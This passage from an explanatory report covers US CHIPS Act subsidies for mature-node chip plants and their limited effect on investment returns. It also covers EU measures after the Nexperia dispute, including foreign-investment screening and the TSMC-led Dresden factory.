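The CHIPS and Science Act provided $39 billion for chip factories and reserved $2 billion of it for mature nodes. In late 2024 the Commerce Department went beyond that minimum by awarding up to $1.6 billion to Texas Instruments for three plants in Texas and Utah, and up to $1.5 billion to GlobalFoundries for plants in New York and Vermont. The first of the Texas plants began production in December 2025.

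These awards address a shortage of fabrication, but they help different buyers. Texas Instruments manufactures chips it designs itself, so its plants offer customers replacements for standard analog chips. GlobalFoundries can make chips that other companies design, so it could help American suppliers that lack an alternative to a PRC-based foundry. The Act's packaging money went mainly to advanced packaging, so the cheap, routine packaging of diodes and microcontrollers remains concentrated in Asia.

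Some of the planned support fell through. The department had offered Microchip $162 million, but the company paused its application in December 2024 as demand for its chips weakened. Wolfspeed filed for bankruptcy before receiving a proposed $750 million grant.

Subsidies may not be enough to revive investment. In the earlier example of a price war, a $150 million factory earned only $5 million a year once its owner had matched the Chinese price. American chipmakers can now claim a tax credit worth 35% of what they invest in a factory. If the whole cost qualified for the credit, and a grant paid another 9%, roughly the share that Texas Instruments received, the company would pay the remaining $84 million. Its return would rise from about 3% to about 6%, well short of the 10% it earned before the price cut. To restore that return, the government would have to pay two-thirds of the cost.

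Subsidies work better when prices are rising, as they were in 2026. They can then bring forward plants that are already close to profitable.

The Act's ten-year limits on recipients' production in China also apply to mature nodes. The department's rules allow recipients to expand an existing mature-node plant there by no more than 10%, and to build a new one only if at least 85% of its output goes into products used in China. Subsidised companies therefore can't add much capacity in China to supply other countries. But they don't have to close or shrink their existing plants, whose exports Beijing could block.

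### European measures since the Nexperia dispute

Europe's main legal response concerns ownership. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to make every member country screen foreign investment in sensitive industries, including semiconductors. EU law had previously left that choice to each government. Screening costs little public money, though it may put off some investors. It can stop a purchase like Wingtech's but does not undo past ones, so Nexperia's ownership remains a matter for the Dutch courts.

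The European Chips Act of 2023 set a goal for the EU to reach one-fifth of world chip production by 2030, but the European Commission later forecast a share of only 11.7%. The most relevant project for carmakers is a factory in Dresden that TSMC is building with Bosch, Infineon and NXP. The German government is contributing €5 billion. The partners expect production to start in 2027 and plan to make up to 40,000 12-inch wafers a month, at nodes from 28 to 12 nanometres.

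The Dresden plant would make 480,000 12-inch wafers a year, equivalent to about 1.1 million 8-inch wafers. Rühlig cites an estimate that imports total 8.2 million wafers a year. The plant would cover about 13% of that if those are 8-inch wafers, and 6% if they are 12-inch. It will not make the simple diodes and transistors that ran short in 2025, which need much older processes.

Neither measure replaces Chinese packaging, which Nexperia is doing itself at its plants elsewhere in Asia.
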